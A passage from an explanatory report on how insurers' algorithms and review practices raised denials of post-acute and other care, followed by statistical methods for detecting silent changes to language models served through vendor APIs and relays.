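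Some insiders called EviCore's algorithm "the dial". Five former employees said that the company could adjust it to send more requests to review. EviCore could review everything that scored below 95% if it wanted more denials, or only requests below 75% if it wanted fewer.

Suppose a contractor receives 1,000 requests in a month and the scores are accurate, so reviewers would deny 12 of every 100 requests with a score of 88%. The numbers below are invented.

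| Score | Requests | Average score | Denials if reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 600 | 98% | 12 |
| 75% to 95% | 250 | 88% | 30 |
| Below 75% | 150 | 60% | 60 |

With the threshold at 75%, reviewers see 150 requests and deny 60, which is 6% of all requests. With the threshold at 95%, they see 400 and deny 90, or 9%. Denials have risen by half, although the guidelines and reviewers are the same and the algorithm still denies no requests itself. A patient with a score of 88% used to be certain of approval and now has a 12% chance of denial. Patients with scores below 75% or above 95% are unaffected.

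In general, if $s_i$ is the score of request $i$ and $\tau$ is the threshold, the expected number of denials is

$$D(\tau) = \sum_{i\,:\,s_i < \tau} (1 - s_i)$$

No term in the sum is negative, so raising the threshold can add denials but never remove any.

The denial count doesn't show whether the 30 extra denials were correct. EviCore could argue that all 30 requests failed the guidelines and that the lower threshold had let them through by mistake. A former account executive told ProPublica something similar, that people can spot gray areas the algorithm might miss. But reviewers make mistakes too. If 20 of the 250 newly reviewed requests fail the guidelines, and reviewers deny those 20 and wrongly deny 10 of the other 230, the total is also 30.

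More reviews also mean less time for each, unless the contractor hires more staff. A doctor who worked at EviCore said her supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour. At that pace, 150 reviews take 10 hours and 400 take almost 27.

Former employees said that when EviCore wasn't saving its insurer clients enough to justify its contracts, it sometimes adjusted the algorithm without telling them. Insurers could also ask for a change in the other direction, toward more approvals, if doctors or employers complained about rejections.

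Cigna replied on EviCore's behalf that the company uses algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care", and EviCore said it doesn't interpret its guidelines differently for different clients. Both statements could be true even if the former employees are right about the threshold. The threshold determines whether anyone consults the guidelines at all, so two clients can have different denial rates even if reviewers read the guidelines the same way for both. The reply is harder to reconcile with the account of another former employee, who said executives would ask for closer attention to the guidelines when a particular client wasn't seeing savings.

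ProPublica didn't publish a record of EviCore's settings over time. The nearest thing is a 2019 presentation to Vermont's Medicaid program, in which denial rates for cardiac imaging ranged from 6.1% in one three-month period to almost 15% in another. A change in the threshold could explain the difference, but so could a change in the mix of cases, and doctors had cut their cardiology requests by 38% in a little over a year. A spokesperson for the program said the state did not consider EviCore's recommendations unfair or unsound.

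### What CVS counted as a mistake

Documents from CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, show how a company might choose such a threshold. They appear in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The report is based on more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. It concerns care after a hospital stay, known as post-acute care, which includes skilled nursing facilities, inpatient rehabilitation facilities that provide intensive therapy, and long-term acute care hospitals for patients who remain critically ill for an extended period.

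In 2019 CVS tested a model that predicted whether its staff would approve an inpatient request. Automatic approval saves a reviewer's time, but the insurer may pay for a stay the reviewer would have denied. CVS called such an approval a "Mistake". It ran the same past requests through the model at two settings, one to "Maximize savings" and the other to "Maximize auto-approvals".

| Medicare Advantage requests | Maximize savings | Maximize auto-approvals |
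|---|---|---|
| "Mistake" approvals | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Net result for CVS | About $3.6 million saved | More than $400,000 lost |

The 0.6-point difference amounted to fewer than 3,000 of nearly half a million requests. It added more than $8 million in medical costs, or more than $2,600 for each of those requests. For post-acute care, the "Mistake" rate was 5.2% even at the stricter setting, compared with 0.5% for ordinary hospital admissions. A later presentation suggested automatically approving 12.2% of all Medicare Advantage inpatient requests, but only 2.0% of those for post-acute care.

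Choosing between these settings did not require changing any medical guideline. The comparison also treated the staff's own decisions as correct. If reviewers had been denying stays that met Medicare's rules, approving those stays would have counted as a mistake. CVS told the subcommittee that it did not use the model for admissions until May 2023, and then only for skilled nursing facilities. It also said that it kept trying to approve more requests automatically and that none of its technologies could issue a final denial.

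CVS might also have increased denials by requiring approval for more care, without judging any particular patient's request more strictly. Some patients would then be denied care that CVS used to pay for without review. The subcommittee's staff suspect that CVS widened its reviews of post-acute care in this way. Between 2019 and 2022, requests for this care rose by 57.5%, while enrollment grew by roughly 40%. Multiplying the number of requests for each type of facility by its denial rate gives about 36,000 denials in 2019 and 61,000 in 2022, a rise of 70%. The combined denial rate rose only from 24% to 26%.

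A footnote in the staff report weakens this explanation. CVS had consistently required approval for all inpatient stays, including post-acute stays, so the extra requests may mean only that doctors were ordering more of this care per member. The agenda for a March 2022 meeting is firmer evidence of why CVS kept its requirements. According to the agenda, CVS had put off a plan to reduce the overall volume of prior authorization because the effect on savings was "too large to move forward".

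### Rising denials at UnitedHealthcare

The biggest change in the Senate data was at UnitedHealthcare, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer. The table gives its denial rates before any appeal.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Long-term acute care hospitals | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
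| All post-acute care | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |

The company's denial rate for all care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6% between 2019 and 2022, because post-acute care is a small part of the total. Only this overall rate was public.

A shift between types of facility can't explain the rise in the denial rate. Skilled nursing made up 84% of the post-acute requests in 2019 and 83% in 2022, and applying the 2022 denial rates to the 2019 mix still gives an overall rate of 22.6%. Medicare's written criteria don't explain the rise either. They stayed much the same, except that the government relaxed some admission requirements during the pandemic, which should have reduced denials. The patients within each group may have changed, but the subcommittee's staff found no sign that members needed such care less.

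In early 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee considered a tool called the "HCE Auto Authorization Model". It sorted requests into those the company could approve automatically and those its clinical staff had to review. Its factors included how often the company already denied the service, the potential for fraud or waste, and the labor costs that automatic approval would save. Using past denial rates could create a loop like the one with stored precedents, in which more denials for a service lead to more reviews of it, which lead to more denials. The documents don't show whether this happened.

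According to the minutes for April 16, 2021, initial tests of the model had led to faster handling and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning more denials. The minutes attribute the increase to "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review". The following month, the committee tentatively approved the model and agreed to check later whether some automatic decisions should go to review instead. The staff report acknowledges that clinicians still made the denials, but those who used the model denied more requests.

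### Better detection or a stricter rule

The company's explanation is plausible. If 100 of 1,000 files contain a therapist's note showing that the patient has recovered enough to go home, and reviewers used to notice 40 of these notes, a tool that points out all 100 would raise denials from 4% to 10% and bring decisions closer to the written criteria. But the same rise could occur if the tool draws attention to facts whose importance the criteria leave open, such as a daughter who lives nearby, and reviewers treat those facts as decisive. The reviewers would then be applying a stricter rule.

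Either way, the applied criteria have changed, and the dispute is about whether they moved toward or away from the written criteria. Physicians who didn't know the outcomes could settle it by rereading requests that the old process approved and the new one denied. UnitedHealthcare's minutes record that someone had "validated" the increase, but not how.

Comparisons with other insurers give mixed evidence on whether UnitedHealthcare's earlier reviews were lax. Its denial rates for skilled nursing fit that idea. In 2019 its rate was far below Humana's 7.1% and CVS's 18.8%, and even its 2022 rate of 12.6% was below CVS's. But in 2022 it denied 71.4% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, while the other two each denied about 50%.

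Appeal results suggest that better detection is not the whole explanation. In a letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cite federal data showing that the insurer reversed 99.7% of appealed skilled nursing denials. If reviewers had found solid evidence against these requests, more of the denials would probably have stood. Still, appealed cases may be unusually strong, and appeals may include documents that the first reviewer lacked. Insurers also have a reason to reverse their own denials. When a plan upholds a denial, the case goes automatically to an outside reviewer, and reversals at that stage affect the plan's public star rating, according to an internal Humana presentation.

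For inpatient rehabilitation, the correct coverage decision is in dispute. Federal auditors had found that many rehabilitation stays paid for by Medicare did not meet its coverage and documentation requirements. A newer audit by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), *Unclear Medicare Requirements Led to Differing Interpretations of Inpatient Rehabilitation Facility Documentation* (2026), attributes part of the disagreement to vague rules. When a written rule supports two readings, detecting the relevant facts more accurately won't show which reading is right.

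The dates don't show what caused the increase either. UnitedHealthcare's skilled nursing denial rate had almost tripled, from 1.4% to 4.1%, in the year before the committee first saw the model, and the Senate documents don't establish that the company used the model on post-acute requests. During 2021 UnitedHealthcare also moved its post-acute care to naviHealth, a contractor its parent company had bought the year before. The steepest rise came in 2022, naviHealth's first full year in charge, so the contractor may have contributed to that rise, but it can't have caused the earlier increase on its own.

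By the end of 2022, UnitedHealthcare staff were discussing how to use machine learning to identify denials that patients were likely to appeal. An internal email describes the aim as making the correct decision early enough to avoid an appeal. The subcommittee's staff point out that this would direct the extra care to denials likely to be appealed rather than to wrongful denials in general. If the company had gone ahead, two patients with the same medical facts could have received different decisions because one seemed more likely to appeal. The emails contain no evidence that the company carried out the proposal.

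### How a prediction became a target

NaviHealth's main tool was nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need care. According to Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, it uses a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function to find similar people in a database of 6 million past patients. It then produces a six-page report with the patient's expected needs, length of stay and target discharge date. Staff run it while the patient is in the hospital and again after arrival at a nursing facility.

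The algorithm predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of care. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day, although she couldn't dress herself or push a walker without help. A federal judge later called that decision "at best, speculative". Because the estimate is based on similar patients, those who recover more slowly than most of their group may lose coverage too soon if the insurer treats the estimate as a deadline.

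Former naviHealth employees told Ross and Herman that this was increasingly how the company used it. Several found the algorithm helpful and blamed how managers applied it. The predicted date had been a guide until Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth in 2020. Managers then questioned staff who tried to extend a stay beyond that date. The target for 2023, according to internal documents, was to keep stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and former employees said they could lose their jobs for missing it.

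This leaves case managers little room. A case manager with 50 patients whose predicted stays average 16 days would have 800 predicted days and, if the target covers all the patients together, a margin of 8 days. An association of nursing homes described a real patient for whom the algorithm predicted 13.2 days, but whose doctors had prescribed intravenous medicine for another 16 days. Covering those 16 days would take twice the case manager's entire margin.

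Because reviewers gave nH Predict's prediction more weight, a patient with the same prediction and the same medical record became less likely to get extra days. This change required no edit to nH Predict or to Medicare's coverage rules, so an engineer who compared the software before and after would not have detected it.

NaviHealth denies that the tool decides coverage. It says it uses nH Predict to inform families and providers about the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. Patients have challenged this account in a lawsuit, *Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. The evidence that managers enforced the predicted dates is fairly strong, since internal documents match the accounts of several former employees. But it doesn't show how many denials would have been approvals without the target.

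The evidence about admissions is weaker. Notes under a slide in a January 2022 presentation describe a naviHealth coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal [post-acute care] placement". UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the slide was wrong if it implied the algorithm made prior authorization decisions about admission. The subcommittee's staff couldn't establish who wrote the notes or for whom.

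Providers also suspected naviHealth of applying rules that appear in no published criteria. A hospital case manager in Texas wrote to federal regulators that naviHealth would not approve skilled nursing for anyone who could walk at least 50 feet, even a patient who lived alone or had poor balance. Mrs. Dunne can walk 20 feet, so this rule would not exclude her now, but it might after a week of good progress in therapy. The rule is one case manager's inference from the denials she had seen. A vignette test that varied only the walking distance could check it.

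### Training reviewers at Humana

At Humana, the suspected cause of change was the instruction of medical reviewers rather than software. The reviewers hold regular "Case Concordance Conferences", in which they decide a sample case and then discuss it. Humana says these meetings promote accuracy and consistency. In June 2020, seven reviewers considered a request for care at a long-term acute care hospital, and four voted to deny it. Two sessions on the same kind of hospital followed in November and December 2021, each with more than 120 reviewers, and in both the answer deemed correct was denial.

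The sessions presented widely used medical guidelines but also stressed cost. One presentation called long-term hospitals a "high cost intervention" that deserved the same deliberation as high-risk procedures. Another told reviewers not to approve a long-term hospital just because no nursing facility would accept a patient whose needs were too complex or costly, since the patient could wait in the ordinary hospital until a place became available.

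Consistency and strictness are hard to separate here. If four of seven reviewers would deny a borderline request, a patient has a 57% chance of denial. Training all seven to give the same answer makes their decisions consistent, but it also raises that chance to 100% if the answer is denial or lowers it to zero if the answer is approval. Other Humana training materials do include cases that call for approval.

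Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose 54%, from 39.9% in 2020 to 61.4% in 2022. However, 2020 is a poor baseline because Humana had relaxed some of its requirements during the pandemic. In 2019 the rate was 57.3%, only about four points below the 2022 figure. The staff report presents the increase from 2020 to 2022 as a jump that followed the training, but the rate had already risen to 49.5% in 2021, and the training wasn't held until November of that year. The training may have contributed to the rest of the rise, but so could the end of the pandemic measures.

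Humana also revised its letter templates. In late 2019 a lead medical director added clearer statements of the coverage criteria and called the changes "important for denial purposes" because they helped the company win appeals. The new wording was accurate, and most patients would presumably prefer a clearer letter. But better-written denials can survive appeal more often, so a change in templates can alter final outcomes without affecting the initial denial rate.

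Some Humana staff objected to letters that suggested hospice, which is care for the dying, as an alternative to a long-term hospital. In a later revision, in June 2022, medical reviewers made that wording optional. But a training script from March 2023 still told new physician reviewers to consider whether hospice was more appropriate, and it stated that "a vast majority of these cases will not meet necessity criteria". A family could therefore receive a letter that didn't mention hospice even though the reviewer had been trained to consider it.

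### Cigna's batches of denials

Cigna's PxDx system is often cited alongside these cases, but the main complaint about it concerns how doctors reviewed the claims it flagged. For certain low-cost tests and procedures, PxDx compares the procedure on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it acceptable. In an earlier investigation with the Capitol Forum, ProPublica reported that company doctors signed off on denials for mismatched claims in batches, without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

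One claim was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, a physician, received a letter signed by a Cigna medical director saying that the test was not "medically necessary". Laws and regulations in many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so a reader would assume that a doctor had reviewed this one. An outside reviewer later found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

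Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews deny nobody care because they take place after treatment. It also said it was "incorrect" to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them. It declined to explain further.

If the reporting is right, Cigna did not give claims the review that its letters implied. The company had worked this way for more than a decade, so the mismatch was not drift, and a replay test on claims from two successive years might have found no change.

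In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as heart rate and sweating. It then considered adding the test to the PxDx list, and estimated that this would lead it to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. Cigna acknowledged in an internal presentation that customers would have a worse experience, but it added the test. ProPublica doesn't report whether the company told doctors beforehand, so it's unclear whether the change was silent.

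Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, said it let Cigna cheaply identify claims that it already had a right to deny. The usual review of a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so it had been cheaper to pay small claims without checking them. In practice, Cigna approved nearly all of those claims, whatever its written rule required. When automation makes checks cheap, an insurer can start enforcing a rule it had long ignored, and patients and doctors may have come to rely on the old leniency.

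### Federal data from 2024 and after

In June 2026 HHS OIG published two reports on post-acute care requests from June 2024. The reports covered 19 companies with 29.3 million members, about 86% of Medicare Advantage enrollment, according to PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in long-term care. The table shows OIG's figures, as reported by the Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group, alongside the Senate subcommittee's figures for 2022.

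| Initial denials | UnitedHealthcare | Humana | CVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient rehabilitation, 2022 | 71.4% | 51.3% | 48.1% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 66% | 54% | 51% |
| Long-term acute care hospitals, 2022 | 83.7% | 61.4% | 72.5% |
| Long-term acute care hospitals, June 2024 | 71% | 72% | 80% |

For skilled nursing, UnitedHealthcare's rate was nearly the same as before, at 12.9% compared with 12.6%. Humana's more than doubled, from 6.3% to 13.5%, according to Senator Blumenthal's office, in *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*. (The letter to Humana reproduced there also gives 72% as the company's denial rate for inpatient rehabilitation, but that is the figure for long-term hospitals.)

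The senators wrote to all three insurers that prior authorization's effect on post-acute care had, "if anything, intensified". That fits Humana, but UnitedHealthcare's denial rates fell for two of the three types of facility. The senators also told UnitedHealthcare that its increase in skilled nursing denials would mean thousands more denials a year. At its 2022 volume of about 273,000 requests, a 0.3-point increase would mean about 800. The comparison is also weak because it sets a single month against a full year, and the written rules changed between the two periods. Since January 2024, plans may use their own coverage criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established.

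Denial rates also differed by who processed the requests. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* reports that naviHealth handled half of all skilled nursing requests and denied 14% of them, while insurers that processed requests themselves denied 11% and other contractors 9%. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. Case mix might explain some of the gap, since insurers and their contractors denied 40% of requests from nursing home residents and 11% of those from everyone else. But the senators' letter reports that among nursing home residents alone, naviHealth's denial rate was nearly 50% higher than other insurers', so case mix is less likely to explain the whole difference.

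TechTarget quotes HHS OIG as saying that extreme rates may reflect differences in how insurers "interpret or apply coverage criteria". Someone has to read the files to find out, as HHS OIG (2022) did for a sample of denials from 2019. It found that 18% of the denied payment requests met both Medicare's coverage rules and the insurer's billing rules. Most of those denials came from human error, such as overlooking a document, or from processing faults, such as a system that the insurer had not programmed or updated correctly. A rise in denials can therefore come from a missed software update as well as from a deliberate effort to save money.

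HHS OIG plans another review of case files, this time for post-acute care. It has also asked CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, to collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed with this recommendation, which HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* lists as open. In July 2026 the senators asked each insurer whether it still barred AI from making final denials and, if not, when the policy had changed and which documents recorded the change.

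## Testing whether the underlying model has changed

Larkfield can log its own prompt edits and threshold changes, but it rents its language model from a vendor. It sends text to the vendor's servers and receives text back through an application programming interface (API), without seeing the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. If the vendor replaces the weights but keeps the model's name, Larkfield's logs won't show the change. To check for such a change, Larkfield can send the same prompts in March and April and compare the answers.

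### Two hypotheses and two kinds of error

Let $\theta_0$ be the model's parameters in March and $\theta_1$ its parameters in April. The test has to choose between

$$H_0: \theta_0 = \theta_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_1: \theta_0 \neq \theta_1$$

A test gives a false positive when it signals a change although the model is the same, and a false negative when it misses a change. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a change when there is one, or one minus the false-negative rate.

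Making a test more sensitive usually causes more false alarms, which add up when a deployer tests often. A test with a 5% false-positive rate, run every hour, would produce about 438 false alarms a year on a model that never changed.

Larkfield has access only to the model's output, so in practice it tests whether the probabilities of different answers have changed. The same parameters can give slightly different output on different chips or with different software, so an alarm may mean that the vendor changed its servers rather than the model.

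### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two collections of answers to the same prompts. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If $P$ is the distribution of answers in March, $Q$ the distribution in April, and $k(y,y')$ the similarity of two answers, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P,\,y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

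In words, it is the average similarity between two March answers, plus the average similarity between two April answers, minus twice the average similarity between a March answer and an April one. If the distributions are the same, the result is zero. Gao and her coauthors measure similarity by counting the positions at which two answers contain the same token, which is a word or part of a word.

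For example, a model might answer a prompt "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time in March, then give each answer half the time in April. Two March answers match with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, two April answers match with probability 0.50, and a March answer matches an April answer with probability 0.50. The MMD is $0.68 + 0.50 - 2 \times 0.50 = 0.18$.

Random variation keeps the estimate from being exactly zero even when nothing has changed. A permutation test shows how large the estimate can get by chance. The tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups many times, and calculates the MMD for each split. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an MMD at least as large as the original estimate.

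In the main experiment, the prompts were 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles, which the model had to continue for 50 tokens. The test had to detect watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text, and quantization, which stores the parameters with less precision to save money. With ten answers per prompt and a 5% false-positive rate, its median power was 77.4%. It also detected fine-tuning, or further training, more than half the time after only 42 small updates, even when the training material was computer code, which has little to do with Wikipedia.

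A clean result from such a test makes a model change less likely but does not rule it out. If the chance that the vendor changed the model was 10% before the test, and the test has 77.4% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2.6%.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a particular model offered by a particular company. All served Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes, so the researchers could run the originals for comparison. Each audit cost less than $1. They found that 11 endpoints gave different distributions of answers from the originals. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

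*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) evaluated the test less favorably. It reports that for smaller models the test detected quantization less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5%, about what random alarms would achieve. It also found large distances between the outputs of copies of the same model running on different software. Larkfield would partly avoid this problem by comparing its vendor's output with earlier output from the same vendor, but a software update in between could still set off an alarm.

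The similarity measure can also ignore wording. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to AI agents that choose among tools, counting two runs as similar only if the agent made the same choice on the same type of task. With a fixed list of options, the MMD is then zero only if every option is as likely as before.

### Tracking the probability of one token

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token before it produces one. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use these values to monitor a model by sending it the prompt "x" and requesting one token of output.

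The log probabilities fluctuate even when the model is the same, because other customers' requests affect the calculation and successive requests may run on different chips. The method therefore averages them over several requests. If $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two periods, and $n$ tokens appear in the results, the test statistic is

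$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

A permutation test again gives the p-value. Suppose the average log probability of one token moves from −0.50 to −0.70 and that of another from −1.20 to −1.00. Then $S = (0.20 + 0.20)/2 = 0.20$. The first token's probability has fallen from about 61% to 50%. Someone who saw only the chosen tokens would need roughly 300 answers from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the 5% level. With log probabilities, ten requests from each period can be enough if the fluctuations are small.

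To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five open-weight models by fine-tuning them, adding random noise to their weights or deleting some weights. Log-probability tracking reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, whereas the MMD test detected deletions reliably only when half the weights were gone. All the methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

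Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each run of 24 readings with the 24 before it. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints and 7 providers. That is about 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, and they probably missed smaller changes because the threshold was strict.

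Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, although users might expect models with published weights to be more stable. The choice of endpoints only partly explains this. OpenAI, xAI and Azure, where the monitored models were presumably closed, accounted for about a quarter of the monitoring time but only three of the changes, none of them at OpenAI. Any company can host an open-weight model using its own software and numerical precision, so hosts can alter the model's output in many ways.

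When the researchers asked some of the providers about early cases in June and July 2025, none confirmed the changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

The method works only where the provider returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, 23% of the endpoints that responded returned them. A provider that recognized the letter "x" as a monitoring request could also hide other changes by keeping its answer to that request constant, though being caught could damage its reputation.

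### Prompts on which the model is nearly undecided

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that achieves similar sensitivity without log probabilities. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts where two tokens are tied, or almost tied, as the model's first choice.

The method relies on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. A model gives each token a score. If only two tokens matter and their scores differ by $d$, the probability of the higher-scoring one at temperature $T$ is

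$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

When two tokens are tied, $d = 0$ and each has a 50% chance at any temperature above zero. If a tiny update gives one token a lead of 0.02, its probability rises to only 50.5% at a temperature of 1, but to 88% at 0.01, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. If the token had started with a lead of 2, the model would have chosen it almost every time at low temperature both before and after the update, so its outputs would not reveal the change.

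The paper proves a general version of this result. For two tokens, its signal-to-noise ratio reduces to

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 = \frac{p(1-p)}{T^2}\,\delta^2$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the gap between the scores. At a tie, $p(1-p)$ stays at one quarter while $T^2$ shrinks, so the ratio grows without limit. When one token leads, $p(1-p)$ shrinks much faster than $T^2$, and the ratio falls to zero.

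Exact ties should be very rare, but rounding and fluctuations in the servers' calculations make them common enough to find. The tester sends many short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. In the standard setup, the tester selects five of these prompts and records 50 answers to each as a reference.

Each later check collects three answers per prompt. The test statistic is the total variation distance between the old and new answers, averaged over the five prompts. For each prompt, this distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each answer. If a prompt goes from an even split to a single answer, its distance is 0.5. Three answers to an evenly split prompt are all the same by chance one time in four, so testing only one prompt would give many false alarms. The chance that this happens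 on all five prompts is $(1/4)^5$, or about one in 1,000.

The table compares the three methods. The detection score is the probability that a test statistic is higher for a changed model than for an unchanged one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The yearly cost assumes GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | Hourly requests | Test statistic | Detection score | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
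| Text comparison | 25 prompts, 50 tokens of output each | MMD between answers | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | The letter "x" once, one token of output | Difference in average log probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | Five short prompts, three times each, one token of output | Difference in shares of each answer | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The figures for text comparison and log-probability tracking come from the 2025 study, in which each test pooled ten rounds of requests from each period. The border-input figures come from the 2026 study, which used nine models and a wider range of changes, so small differences between the two studies' scores mean little. In the 2026 study, text comparison at temperature zero reached a score of 0.88 but cost $67 a year.

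Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on about three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints. They also checked a separate set of 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. The public changelog of Together AI, a company that hosts models, confirms one of them. On January 29 the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. A deployer that didn't read the changelog could have kept using the old name without knowing that a new model was producing the answers.

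Newer models are harder to test in these ways. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* indicates that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol accept neither a temperature setting nor requests for log probabilities. Border inputs also exist at higher temperatures, but they are less sensitive.

### Companies that resell access

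Some deployers buy access through a relay, an intermediary that offers many companies' models through one API. A relay can make money by charging for an expensive model and serving a cheaper one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test for this substitution that needs neither log probabilities nor a low temperature.

The test uses five simple questions, each with a fixed set of options, such as picking a letter, a number or a color. Models asked to choose at random tend to favor certain options, and these preferences differ from model to model. The tester first asks a trusted source, usually the model's developer, each question 1,000 times. The tester then asks the relay each question 50 times and uses a chi-squared test, a standard way of comparing counts, to obtain a p-value $p_j$ for each question. The p-values are combined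 as

$$T = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - p_j\right)\right]$$

A large $T$ is evidence of a difference. If four questions give p-values of 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.001, the combined p-value is about 0.005. A single question can therefore reveal the difference, even if the relay recognizes the other four and sends them to the real model.

The researchers took 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and tested all 240 substitutions of one for another. When the relay served the promised model, the average p-value was between about 0.5 and 0.6. For the substitution that was hardest to detect, it was about 0.005. For the four models in the cost analysis, one audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and collecting the reference answers cost at most 96 cents.

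A relay might also substitute another model for only some requests. In simulations, Miao and colleagues estimated the share of substituted requests from the mixture of answers. When half the requests went to a substitute, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per question and below 2 points with 500. A deployer with reference answers from both models could use the same calculation to investigate a routing fault like the one that affected Claude in 2025.

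The test also raised alarms when the researchers kept the same model but changed its instructions or settings. Asking DeepSeek's model for direct answers, or for answers in a particular format, set off the alarm at least 99% of the time. Even a neutral instruction or a slightly different setting sometimes set it off, although Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of audits after these minor changes.

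### What providers promise

Anthropic makes the most explicit promise about stability. According to its *Model IDs and versioning*, it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID. Older IDs contain a date, and some have a shorter alias that points to the latest dated version. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, IDs have had no date, but each still refers to a single fixed version. The promise doesn't cover the servers around the model, where Anthropic may change its request router, safety classifiers or sampling software. It acknowledges that such changes occasionally cause minor differences in behavior.

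OpenAI offers "snapshots" that let customers lock in a version so that its behavior stays consistent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one snapshot, which has the same undated name as the model itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* describes the shorter name GPT-5.6 as an alias that routes requests to that model. A deployer that uses an alias gets whichever model the provider points it to. Google divides its Gemini models into stable, preview, latest and experimental versions, and says that stable models "usually don't change", a weaker promise than Anthropic's.

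Even a fixed version is available only for a limited time. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. On September 30, 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it did so on November 30. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialized variants, but may give only about two weeks for previews. It may also act faster in any of these cases if safety or compliance requires it. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on January 14, 2027, which is only three months' notice for what appear to be generally available models.

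Requests to Anthropic's retired models fail, and Google says the same of its retired models. The deployer can hardly miss this failure, unlike Together AI's redirection. But after the shutdown, the deployer may have no way to collect more answers from the old model. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for continued access, and some cloud platforms set their own retirement dates for Anthropic's models, but Larkfield can't count on either. It should therefore save its reference answers before the model is retired, even if it has pinned its system to a fixed version.

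### A changed model and changed decisions

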